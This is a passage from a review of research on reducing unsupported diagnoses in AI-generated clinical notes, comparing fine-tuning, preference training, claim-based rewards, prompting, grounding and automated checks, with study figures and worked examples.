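Hegselmann and colleagues ran the first clear test of whether fine-tuning on cleaner examples helps. They first wrote a protocol for marking errors in the instructions patients take home from hospital. Two sixth-year medical students marked the shortest piece of text that made each statement wrong and gave it one of 11 labels. Nine labels are for unsupported facts, such as a condition, a medication or a time. The other two are for facts that contradict the source and facts that are medically incorrect. The students worked separately and then agreed on a final version.

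The protocol allows general medical knowledge and some inference. A summary may mention pain if the source describes severe trauma, because a condition that follows from another is not an error. Inferring an ulcer from pain goes from symptom to cause instead, so it would probably count as an "unsupported condition". That label also covers symptoms and findings, so it is only a rough measure of unsupported diagnoses.

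The students found 286 errors in 100 summaries written by doctors, and 52 of those errors (18 percent) were unsupported conditions. In 100 summaries written by models, they found 114 errors, including 27 unsupported conditions (24 percent). The doctors, unlike the models, could draw on information outside the short source text.

The team then cleaned the 100 doctor-written summaries by hand, deleting each unsupported fact or replacing it with a useful one from the source. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones. GPT-4 received five original examples, five cleaned examples or none in its prompt, which isn't fine-tuning because it leaves the model unchanged. Each version wrote summaries for the same 20 patients:

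| Model | Examples | Errors per summary | Unsupported conditions, total | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 100 original | 2.60 | 16 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 7 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4 | 5 original | 0.70 | 2 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 1 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.45 | 1 | 0.82 |

Cleaning helped Llama 2 most with the errors that matter clinically. Unsupported conditions fell from 16 to 7 and unsupported medication details from 9 to 1. These two reductions account for 17 of the 21 errors avoided. The model left out no more key facts than before.

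In one example, the source included advice to increase a patient's metformin, a diabetes drug, after discharge. The model trained on original summaries generated an instruction to take 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose that wasn't in the source. Hegselmann and colleagues count this among additions that "can be considered reasonable advice", which seems lenient because the model invented the dose.

Llama 2 seems to have reproduced the doctors' error patterns quite closely. Trained on the original summaries, it made 2.60 errors per summary, compared with 2.86 for the doctors. But it added unsupported conditions more often (0.80 per summary against 0.52), so imitation may not be the whole explanation.

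These results are less certain than they look. The number of errors varied widely between summaries, and the drop of 1.05 is only about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of Llama 2 summaries are treated as independent samples, so it could be due to chance. Comparing the summaries patient by patient might give a more certain result. The experiment also didn't test Llama 2 without fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning itself reduces errors, only that fine-tuning on clean examples led to fewer errors than fine-tuning on messy ones. GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with five clean ones.

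Cleaning by hand is also slow. Labelling the doctors' summaries took each student 30 hours, plus six hours to settle disagreements. With the best prompt, GPT-4 found only about a fifth of the errors, and about four in five of its flags were wrong. Adams automated the cleaning by training a second model to rewrite unsupported sentences in the reference summaries. In one example, it removed two cough medicines that the source didn't mention and kept the mention of the cough.

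### Training a model to prefer the corrected version

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, supplied the missing baseline. They used the same task and labelling protocol with a smaller and newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Clinicians marked the errors without knowing which method had produced each summary. The table gives total errors, and relevance is the clinicians' rating of how well a summary covered the key points:

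| Model and method | All errors | Unsupported conditions | Contradicted facts | Relevance (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 29 | 8 | 8 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuned on clinicians' summaries | 57 | 15 | 7 | 3.03 |
| Revised its own draft, no detector | 31 | 10 | 2 | 4.20 |
| Revised its own draft, best detector | 22 | 4 | 5 | 3.95 |
| Preference training | 15 | 3 | 8 | 3.90 |
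| GPT-5, prompt only | 36 | Not reported | Not reported | 4.08 |

Fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries nearly doubled both errors and unsupported conditions in the generated summaries, but it also raised their fluency rating from 4.05 to 4.53.

Preference training avoids copying clinicians' summaries. It shows the model two versions of a text and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Here the team created the pairs automatically:

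1. The model writes a summary.
2. A detector marks passages that seem unsupported.
3. The model rewrites them. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the detector finds nothing more or the process reaches a set limit.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised summary to the first draft.

The best version used MedCAT, software that recognises medical terms and links them to standard vocabularies. As a detector, MedCAT flags medical concepts that appear in the summary but not in the source. Hegselmann and colleagues had already tested this approach on model-written summaries, where only about 3 percent of its flags were correct and it caught a fifth of the errors.

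Oddly, this poor detector gave the best training result, perhaps because flagging so many terms pushed the model towards the source's own vocabulary. The revision instructions pushed the same way, since they told the model not to "invent or infer new diagnoses". This training would discourage sound inferences along with unsound ones. The higher relevance score doesn't rule that out, because it measures coverage of the source's content. Relevance may have gone up because the instructions also told the model to add important facts it had missed.

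A detector that looks for new terms can't detect hardening, such as "possible ulcer" becoming "ulcer", because both versions contain the same term. There is a similar weakness with contradicted facts, which numbered eight both before and after preference training. Revision had reduced them even without a detector, so the preferred summaries probably contained fewer contradictions, but the model didn't learn to avoid them.

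The counts are also small, and the team reported the best of several variants. Even if preference training had no effect on unsupported conditions, a split as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur by chance more than one time in five. The difference between 15 for ordinary fine-tuning and 3 for preference training is much harder to explain by chance.

### Small tuned models against general-purpose ones

A hospital might prefer a small tuned model because it can run on the hospital's own computers. There is conflicting evidence on whether such a model is more faithful than a large general-purpose one. Hegselmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 with no examples made 9 errors in 20 summaries and the better Llama 2 model made 31. Seethakantha and colleagues found the reverse, with 36 errors for GPT-5 and 15 for their tuned Llama 3.1.

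Part of this is probably due to the studies using different reviewers. If the newer counts cover the same 20 patients, as seems likely, GPT-5 made four times as many errors as GPT-4 under the same written protocol. The later model is unlikely to be that much worse, and the second group of clinicians may have applied the protocol more strictly. If so, only comparisons within each study are reliable.

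GPT-5 also scored higher than the tuned Llama for relevance and fluency. Its summaries may have included more information, giving it more chances to make errors, but the study doesn't report their length. The study also doesn't sort GPT-5's errors by type, so we can't compare how often the two models added unsupported conditions.

The choice of starting model may matter as much as the tuning. Gemma 3 4B, half the size of Llama 3.1 8B, made 15 errors with a prompt alone, the same number as Llama after preference training. Training Gemma the same way reduced its errors only to 13. A single clinician marked Gemma's summaries, so its totals aren't strictly comparable with the others. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and its results may not hold for newer general-purpose models.

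### Higher scores, less support

Developers often judge a tuned model by how closely its notes match a clinician's. Neupane, Tripathi and colleagues (2024), in *CLINICSUM*, fine-tuned models on 1,473 pairs of conversations and summaries that doctors had checked and corrected. Their system picks out the parts of a conversation relevant to a SOAP note, then gives them to the tuned model. The system beat other models on ROUGE and BERTScore, and experts rated its summaries highly, but none of these measures counts unsupported diagnoses.

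An experiment with clinicians' edits shows that a high match can even be a warning sign. Doctors' corrections to AI drafts are less suitable as training material than they look, because doctors also add things the software had no way of knowing. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined edits to the Assessment and Plan in 30,000 encounters recorded by an AI scribe, and estimated that more than 45 percent of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's input did not support. The researchers worked with Abridge, a company that makes AI scribes.

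Real edits are not public, so the team simulated them. Three small models drafted hospital summaries from patients' notes, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match what the patient's own doctor had written. The team then fine-tuned each model on the edited versions of its drafts:

| Model | Overlap with doctors' summaries (0–1) | Accuracy against the patient's notes (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
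| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

The overlap score counts the medical concepts that a model's summary shares with the reference summary. After fine-tuning, it rose for every model while accuracy fell, steeply for two of them, even though the team had removed unsupported details from the reference summaries before scoring. A developer who looked only at overlap would have thought the training had worked.

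Jeong and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to identify individual edits and undo the unsupported ones before training. This kept much of the gain in overlap and largely preserved accuracy. The more unsupported edits they removed, the better supported the resulting summaries were. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight cases, they found the untuned models' summaries better supported than those from models trained on raw edits. Models trained on filtered edits did as well as or better than the untuned ones in nine cases. For one model's drafts, the filter agreed with clinicians about whether an edit had support only 78 percent of the time.

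The study doesn't count diagnoses separately, and its filter can miss unsupported ones because it acts only on edits. If a draft contains "peptic ulcer disease" and the doctor overlooks it, the filter has no edit to undo, and the diagnosis goes into the training set as approved text.

Filtering could also discard useful corrections. Hedges like those Zhou and colleagues found in clinicians' edits could teach a model to write "possible ulcer" instead of "ulcer". But the stricter of Jeong's two filters also undoes edits that reflect personal style, which the team notes can include changes in certainty. Undoing such a hedge would restore the overconfident diagnosis. The risk is real because the software agreed with experts about which edits were personal only 52 percent of the time.

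### Rewarding individual claims

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a finished note to imitate. The model writes several notes, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, applied this to Llama 3.1 8B at Oracle Health. For each consultation the model wrote three notes, and GPT-4o broke the notes and the transcript into claims. The reward combines two measures:

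- precision = share of the note's claims that the transcript supports
- recall = share of the transcript's claims that the note contains
- reward = 10 × (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

The fraction, known as F1, is high only if both measures are high, so a model can't earn a good reward by writing just a few safe sentences. Training then favours whichever of the three notes score above their average.

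On new consultations from the same collection, recall rose from 0.646 to 0.692 and precision from 0.844 to 0.899, which means the share of unsupported claims fell from about 16 to 10 percent. On ACI-Bench, a set of simulated visits that the model had not trained on, that share fell from about 11 to 9 percent. A variant that gave no reward to notes with an F1 below 0.6 did about as well after two rounds of training instead of three.

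The main test used the same scoring system as the training, which favours the trained model. Jhaveri and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare the trained model's notes with the untrained model's. GPT-5 counted fewer hallucinations in the trained model's notes but showed almost no preference between the two for factuality. The researchers measured unsupported claims of every kind and give no separate figure for diagnoses. Omissions fell most clearly in the Subjective and Plan sections, not in the Assessment.

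### What a strict reward could suppress

*Beyond Literal Summarization* warns that strict scoring would train models to stop inferring. No study has measured what a claim-based reward does to justified inferences, but the arithmetic gives some idea. Suppose the stomach-pain transcript contains 40 claims. A note makes 30 claims, of which 28 match the transcript and the other two are the ulcer and reflux disease. Precision is 28/30, recall is 28/40, and the reward is 8.00. These are the alternatives:

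| Change to the note | Reward |
|---|---|
| Keep both unstated diagnoses | 8.00 |
| Write "possible" before each | 8.00, if the judge still finds no support |
| Delete both | 8.24 |
| Delete both, and hypertension too | 8.06 |

The model's reward rises if it deletes the two diagnoses, but not if it only hedges them. A strict judge may reject "possible ulcer" just as it rejects "ulcer", because nobody in the consultation raised either diagnosis for this patient. The reward would then train the model to omit the ulcer, even though a clinician might have welcomed it as a suggestion.

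A diagnosis stated in the transcript is safer to include than an unstated one. If the model leaves out hypertension, it loses 0.18 points because recall falls. The reward even favors including details the model is unsure about. Adding a claim that could match something in the transcript raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a match exceeds half the current F1, which is only 39 percent at an F1 of 0.78. An unstated diagnosis can't raise recall, since the transcript's list of claims doesn't include it. Adding one raises the expected reward only if the chance that the judge accepts it exceeds the note's current precision, which is about 90 percent for the trained model.

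If the reward didn't include recall, the model could also learn to omit stated diagnoses. Suppose a speaker states that a patient has hypertension, and the judge has a 95 percent chance of accepting that diagnosis and is certain to accept every other claim in the note. Under a reward based on precision alone, the model would still get a slightly higher expected score by leaving hypertension out. It would probably first omit diagnoses that speakers mention indirectly or in everyday language.

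The tests so far show no such loss of stated content. Cleaned examples did not make Llama 2 omit more key facts. With preference training, relevance rose, and with the claim-based reward, recall rose. But these measures give little or no credit for a sound diagnosis that the source doesn't state, so they can't show whether a model has stopped making such diagnoses.

Pushing a model towards completeness can also add unsupported claims. Hossain and colleagues had models revise draft notes, without fine-tuning, to add whatever the drafts had missed from the transcript. The revisions added 4,703 claims, and the transcript supported 75 percent of them, though some of the remaining quarter may be mistakes by the judge. They emphasize completeness because, they argue, a doctor can delete a wrong statement on sight but has to remember the visit to notice a missing one.

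Rewarding overlap with a clinician's note would create a different problem, because it would also reward the model for lucky guesses that the transcript does not support. In the rehabilitation study, 17 percent of the unsupported claims in therapists' notes also appeared in drafts by Qwen3-235B. Some of those claims may have been wrongly labeled as unsupported, but the figure was 8 percent even for claims that all five judges agreed lacked support.

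A better reward would use a judge that checks separately whether a diagnosis was stated and whether it was supported. The model would lose points for presenting an ulcer as certain, but not for writing "possible ulcer, not stated in the consultation." It would still lose points for omitting hypertension. The reward would also need a threshold for how likely a disease must be before the model lists it, or the model could earn points by listing every disease that might cause stomach pain.

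## Do grounding, prompting and checking reduce unsupported diagnoses?

A hospital that buys an AI scribe usually can't retrain its model, but it can ask the maker for different instructions, a different way of building the note, or a check on each draft before the doctor sees it. In tests, some of these changes reduced unsupported content and others increased it. Nearly all the results cover errors of every kind, so they are only indirect evidence about diagnoses.

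### Telling the model not to infer

The simplest measure is to tell the model not to add information. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-4 this instruction when it summarized emergency doctors' notes, and 42 of its 100 summaries still contained hallucinations. They did not compare these with summaries written without the instruction, so the instruction may have prevented many hallucinations or none.

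*AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a study by researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system. They gave chatbots fictional patient scenarios that each contained one invented disease, symptom or test, and the chatbots routinely explained the invented term as if it were real. When the researchers added one line to the prompt warning that the information might be inaccurate, the share of answers that elaborated on the invented detail fell from 66 to 44 percent across six models.

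That is a good result for one sentence. But in this experiment the false detail came from the source, whereas a scribe's unsupported diagnosis comes from the model, so a warning to distrust the source might not prevent it.

The prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* bans added diagnoses, requires the notes to support every clinical statement, and requires negated findings to stay negated. Liu and colleagues used it to generate the AI summaries they inserted into patients' charts. Those summaries still led a later model to write extra claims, but these were not necessarily false, so the prompt may have worked as intended.

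Asgari and colleagues tested more changes than anyone else. They revised their prompts and their way of building notes over a series of experiments, each with GPT-4 and 25 consultations. These are the main comparisons:

| Change | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List facts first, then write the note from them | Early structured prompt | Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, and omissions also rose |
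| Rewritten template and style rules, with "unknown" as an option | Early structured prompt | Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 |
| Second model call to review and revise the note | Rewritten prompt | Slightly fewer minor hallucinations and major omissions |
| The same kind of review, added to an error-prone prompt | Early structured prompt | Fewer major hallucinations and omissions |
| New method for filling in customised templates | Rewritten prompt | More major hallucinations and minor omissions |

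Only the first result is large enough to be clear. A split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur by chance more than one time in three even if the rewritten prompt made no difference. The rewritten prompt also changed several things at once, so the fall may not be due to the "unknown" option alone.

Telling a model to avoid unsupported causes also conflicts with having it write an impression under a heading. One of the notes read "Chest pain of unknown origin, possibly stress related", although the physician had not attributed the pain to stress. The reviewer classed this as a major error.

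### Listing the findings before writing

Listing facts first failed badly for Asgari and colleagues, but the idea is older than their experiment and had gone better elsewhere. Nair, Schumacher and Kannan (2023), in *Generating medically-accurate summaries of patient-provider dialogue*, built a system for a telehealth company that works in three stages:

1. GPT-3 lists the symptoms and diseases in the patient's first message and in each later exchange with the doctor. It marks each one as present, absent or unknown.
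2. GPT-3 goes back over the unknown items, because a later answer may have settled them.
3. GPT-3 writes the summary from the conversation and the list together, with separate sections for present, absent and unknown findings.

In the stomach-pain consultation, *H. pylori* would belong under "unknown". The model could put an ulcer there too, if it listed one at all, instead of having to either assert it or leave it out.

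Four doctors compared these summaries of 50 consultations with ones that GPT-3 wrote from a single prompt, and preferred the new summaries 66 percent of the time. They also judged that 28 percent of the new summaries contained incorrect information that could harm the patient if someone acted on it. Often the error was a wrong status, such as marking a symptom absent when the patient had it. The doctors did not rate the harm in the single-prompt summaries, so it is unclear whether the list reduced or increased dangerous errors.

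An automatic comparison with summaries that physicians had corrected gives some idea of where the list helped. The scores combine precision and recall, out of 100:

| Section of the summary | Single prompt | Best version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Present findings | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| Absent findings | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| Unknown findings | 45.4 | 55.8 |
| Medical history | 43.9 | 50.4 |

The list made no real difference to present and absent findings. The gain for unknown findings came almost entirely from the second stage. Without it, the same version scored 46.4. That is encouraging for hedged diagnoses, since an open question is exactly what a model tends to harden. (The version that the doctors preferred was not this one, and its average score was almost the same as the single prompt's.)

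Nair and colleagues may have avoided the failure that Asgari's team met because they gave each item a status and let the model see the conversation again when it wrote the summary. The two teams used different models and tasks, so this is a guess. *KOSMOS* (2026), which describes a system from the University of Alabama, offers some evidence that seeing the conversation helps. The system extracts problems, drugs and tests from the transcript and links them to the lines that mention them. The researchers gave a model this record alone or together with the transcript, and the versions that included the transcript got the highest scores. But the record added little compared with the transcript alone, and the gain in the share of expected claims that the notes contained was too small to distinguish from chance.

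Writing only from a list does not rule out unsupported diagnoses. Given a list with "burning stomach pain" and "daily ibuprofen" on it, a model can infer an ulcer just as it can from a conversation. The model that makes the list may also add the ulcer to it, and a note that includes the ulcer would then be faithful to the list.

A system can guard against this by checking the list itself. *VERGE* (2026) extracts possible symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer from clinical notes and records the evidence for each one, the person it concerns and its assertion status. One component puts these items into a standard format without access to the note, so it can't introduce new evidence. A verifier then checks the full note to see whether the evidence is there and, separately, whether it supports the finding in this patient. An entry of "ulcers" from the stomach-pain transcript would pass the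 first check, because the word is there, but fail the second, because the ulcers were the father's. VERGE doesn't write notes, but a scribe could apply the same two checks to an Assessment.

### Grounding in the patient and grounding in medicine

Developers use "grounding" to mean two things, which have quite different effects on unstated diagnoses. It can mean tying the text to identified passages in the patient's own source, or tying it to general medical knowledge, such as a textbook, a database or a *knowledge graph* (a network of medical concepts and the relationships between them).

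For the ulcer, a search of the consultation finds the father's illness and a remark about what a bacterium can cause, but neither states the diagnosis. A search of a medical database finds that ibuprofen can cause ulcers and that burning pain after meals is a typical symptom. These statements are true but aren't about this man. Whoever inferred the ulcer had already used that knowledge, so retrieving it adds no evidence. It only makes the diagnosis look better supported because it now comes with a reference.

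The instructions for checking medical answers in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) separate general claims about medicine from claims about one patient's case, and send only the general ones for comparison with outside sources. The instructions say of claims about the patient's case, "No external source can confirm these".

Models often confuse whether a statement is medically true with whether the patient's record supports it. *MediEval* (Qu and Färber, 2025) paired hospital records with statements that varied in both respects. In one example, a patient with reflux disease takes omeprazole, and the statement concerns a different class of drug that also treats reflux. The statement is medically true but doesn't describe this patient's treatment.

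Thirteen open models trained for this task labelled 20.5 to 40.9 percent of such true but unsupported statements as supported. The three medical models were better than the rest at recognising statements that were both false and unsupported, but their error rates on true but unsupported statements were unremarkable, at 24 to 25 percent. Medical knowledge therefore seems to help a model reject false medical statements more than it helps the model notice that a plausible statement is not in the record.

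Further training aimed at this confusion lowered the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 28.2 to 18.2 percent. It also eliminated another error, in which the model accepted false statements that combined terms from the record. Qu and Färber asked models to judge ready-made statements rather than write notes, so the percentages don't carry over to scribes, though the pattern probably does.

Access to medical databases may have made Vachhani and colleagues' inference-aware judge more lenient in this way, but they changed the judge's instructions at the same time.

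Medical vocabularies can also make an entry too specific. *KOSMOS* maps what speakers say to the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links many medical vocabularies. The researchers warn that matching a vague remark to a precise concept can add detail nobody gave. "Stomach problems" could easily become "peptic ulcer disease". They also warn that outside knowledge can bring in plausible background that isn't about the patient.

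### A checklist from the transcript

The ambient-note study by Hossain and colleagues used a knowledge graph of the safer kind. They built it from the transcript of each rehabilitation session and used it to find what a finished draft had left out:

1. A model extracts the medical concepts from the transcript and records the lines that mention each one.
2. Software compares these concepts with the draft, allowing for different wording, and lists the missing ones.
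3. A model receives the list, with up to two supporting lines quoted for each concept. It must add every concept that the quoted lines support.

The additions followed the transcript. Among claims in the therapists' notes that the transcript supported, the share that also appeared in the AI notes rose by 4.6 to 9.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the claims it did not support, the share rose by only 0.8 to 2.1 points. If the graph had only led the models to write and guess more, the two increases should have been closer.

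But this method only adds claims, so an unsupported ulcer diagnosis in the first draft would remain in the second. An LLM judge found a quarter of the additions unsupported, or about nine claims per note. Each note also gained about one claim that the therapist had documented, plus many true details that the therapist had not thought worth recording. For anyone worried about unsupported diagnoses, these gains don't justify the added unsupported claims.

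Some of the benefit didn't depend on the graph, either. The model did nearly as well when it received the whole transcript again instead of the checklist, with the same instruction to add what was missing. The checklist recovered only about 5 percent more of the therapists' concepts.

A system could instead use the graph to delete any claim missing from it. Hossain and colleagues advise against this because each graph contained only 8 to 15 percent of the concepts in the therapists' notes. Some of the concepts in the notes never came up in conversation, but a filter this sparse would also delete much that speakers did mention. Grounding in the source can limit additions only if the system uses the source to restrict what it writes, and that requires a much more complete account of the conversation than these graphs gave.

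### Why results on medical questions may not carry over

Kim and colleagues, who define medical hallucination mainly as misleading content, also tested ways to reduce it in 11 models, using seven tasks that involved medical reasoning and finding information. Asking the models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4 percent of the comparisons. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.6 percent to over 97 percent.

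Web search had less consistent effects. In tests of an earlier set of models, Gemini 2.0 Thinking did best with search, while DeepSeek-R1 gained little from it. The researchers note that retrieved information helps less when a model has difficulty reconciling it with information from its training.

By contrast, the study by Wu and colleagues found that 86.3 percent of models did worse with step-by-step reasoning on tasks built from real clinical text.

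The two studies used different models and prompts, but the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. Kim and colleagues used Med-HALT, a set of tests that includes medical exam questions, deliberately nonsensical questions and requests to match research papers with their links. Exam questions require a model to apply medical knowledge. If one describes burning stomach pain and daily ibuprofen and asks for the most likely disease, "peptic ulcer" is correct, and reasoning or a search should help the model reach it. But in a consultation note, that diagnosis would be unsupported if nobody had stated it. A method that helps models infer diagnoses could therefore make them more likely to add unstated ones to notes.

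The scoring differs too. Med-HALT gives one point for a right answer and deducts a quarter point for a wrong one. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20 percent, a threshold few doctors would accept for recording a diagnosis.

Kim and colleagues also had physicians check what models wrote about published hospital cases. When the models were asked to suggest possible diagnoses, the physicians found no hallucinations in the answers of two of them, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is a good result for a model that a doctor asks for ideas, but it has little bearing on a model used as a scribe, because the physicians were judging whether the suggestions were reasonable and the models weren't asked to keep to diagnoses already made.

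### Checking the draft before release

A check can catch errors that the instructions failed to prevent. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that reaches its verdicts without a language model. It splits both the summary and the patient's record into single propositions, then compares them on negation, numbers, the order of events, whether one statement implies another, and similarity of meaning.

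Fixed rules always give the same summary the same verdict, whereas an LLM judge's verdict can change with the wording of its prompt. A rule for negation should also catch a scribe that drops the "null" from "null demyelination". But a similarity measure may miss a diagnosis assigned to the wrong person, because "the patient has an ulcer" is very similar to "the patient's father had an ulcer".

Zeba and colleagues tested the checker on 3,786 propositions from 104 summaries. Its precision was 0.89 and its recall was 0.82, so about 11 percent of its positive verdicts were wrong, and it missed about 18 percent of the propositions that should have received one. These figures don't show how many fewer unsupported diagnoses a doctor would have to find in the finished summaries.

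A check followed by revision can change the draft itself. In Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, a model writes a SOAP note and LLM judges assess it. If the note fails, the model revises it using the judges' comments, and the judges assess it again. The researchers work at Optum, a US health services company, and used 250 synthetic consultations. The table shows the share of notes that passed:

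| Model writing the note | First draft | After up to three rounds | After up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | 26.8% | 75.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.8% | 98.4% | Not tested |

Critical hallucinations in the small model's notes fell from 26 to 6 over five rounds. Checking helped most when the first draft was worst, as it did in the experiments by Asgari and colleagues.

The pass rates are harder to interpret because the judges that guided the revisions also decided which notes passed. Fatehi and colleagues acknowledge this and compared the notes with reference notes that the judges had no access to. The small model's accepted notes were closer to the references than its rejected ones, so the judges' decisions carry some information. But revision made the notes less like the references overall, mainly because the judges favored fuller notes than the references.

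This check can pass a note that contains an unstated diagnosis, partly because it deliberately excuses some unsupported claims as ordinary documentation, including routine wording about possible diagnoses. A note can also pass with some claims that the check counts as errors, as long as no more than 10 percent of its claims are fabricated or doubtful and none of those is critical. If the stomach-pain note contained 30 claims, the ulcer and the reflux disease would be two of them, or 6.7 percent. The note would pass on accuracy even if the judge counted both as fabrications, unless it rated one of them critical.

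A rise in the pass rate could therefore leave the number of unsupported diagnoses unchanged. To reduce that number with such a loop, a hospital would need a separate rule for diagnoses, such as sending back any note that states one as fact when nobody in the consultation did.

The team's software replaces only the sections that the judges criticised and keeps the others exactly as they were, which is worth copying whatever the rule. When asked to revise a whole note, the small model sometimes damaged sections that had been fine, for instance by copying the Plan into the Assessment, and telling it to preserve those sections didn't work well enough. With the software's restriction, a complaint about a missing symptom in the Subjective section can't lead to a new diagnosis in the Assessment.

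Checking the notes also costs far more than writing them. For GPT-4.1, the judges accounted for about $27 of the $29 spent on the 250 notes. The total comes to about 12 cents a note, which few hospitals would object to.

### What the doctor sees

Whatever gets through these stages reaches the doctor, and the layout of the draft affects how easy an unsupported diagnosis is to notice.

One option is to link each statement to the passage it came from. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries for patients with heart failure in which key details link to the original documents. In a pilot study, physicians who relied on the summaries reviewed charts faster and no less accurately. These results suggest that doctors would use such a tool, but the speed and accuracy of chart review don't measure how many unsupported diagnoses the summaries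 contain.

Links work best for exposing details the model invented outright. The age of 54 in the stomach-pain note would have no passage to link to, and the missing link would be easy to notice. The ulcer diagnosis, however, could link to the burning pain and the ibuprofen, and a doctor who clicked would find real quotations and might trust the entry more. To prevent that, the software would have to label each link, with "stated here" for hypertension and "inferred from this" for the ulcer. The links must also point to the right passages. In *KOSMOS*, giving the model the structured record as well as the transcript made its citations about 3 percent more accurate.

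Leaving a field unfilled is simpler. In the study by Fatehi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 did this with little prompting, writing entries such as "Past Medical History: Not documented" an average of 3.44 times per note. The fine-tuned Gemma model never did, presumably because its training notes contained no such entries. A developer that fine-tunes a scribe on ordinary notes could therefore remove this useful behavior without noticing.

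Writing "diagnosis not stated" is better than leaving a blank, which could mean either that the doctor reached no diagnosis or that the scribe missed it. Writing "no diagnosis" would be another unsupported claim. Asgari and colleagues came closest to testing this when they added an "unknown" option, but they made other changes at the same time.

The third design keeps suggested diagnoses out of the note. The Assessment contains only what the doctor said, and a separate list beside it shows "possible peptic ulcer disease", with the evidence, for the doctor to accept, change or ignore. If the doctor signs without reading, the suggestion stays out of the record, whereas a suggestion inside the draft would go in even if it were clearly labelled as inference.

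None of the experiments above tested this layout, and it has the same drawback as literal grounding. If the doctor reached a diagnosis without saying it and then ignored the list, the signed note would lack the reason for the treatment. The next clinician could still ask about it, which is easier than discovering that nobody made a diagnosis that appears in the chart.
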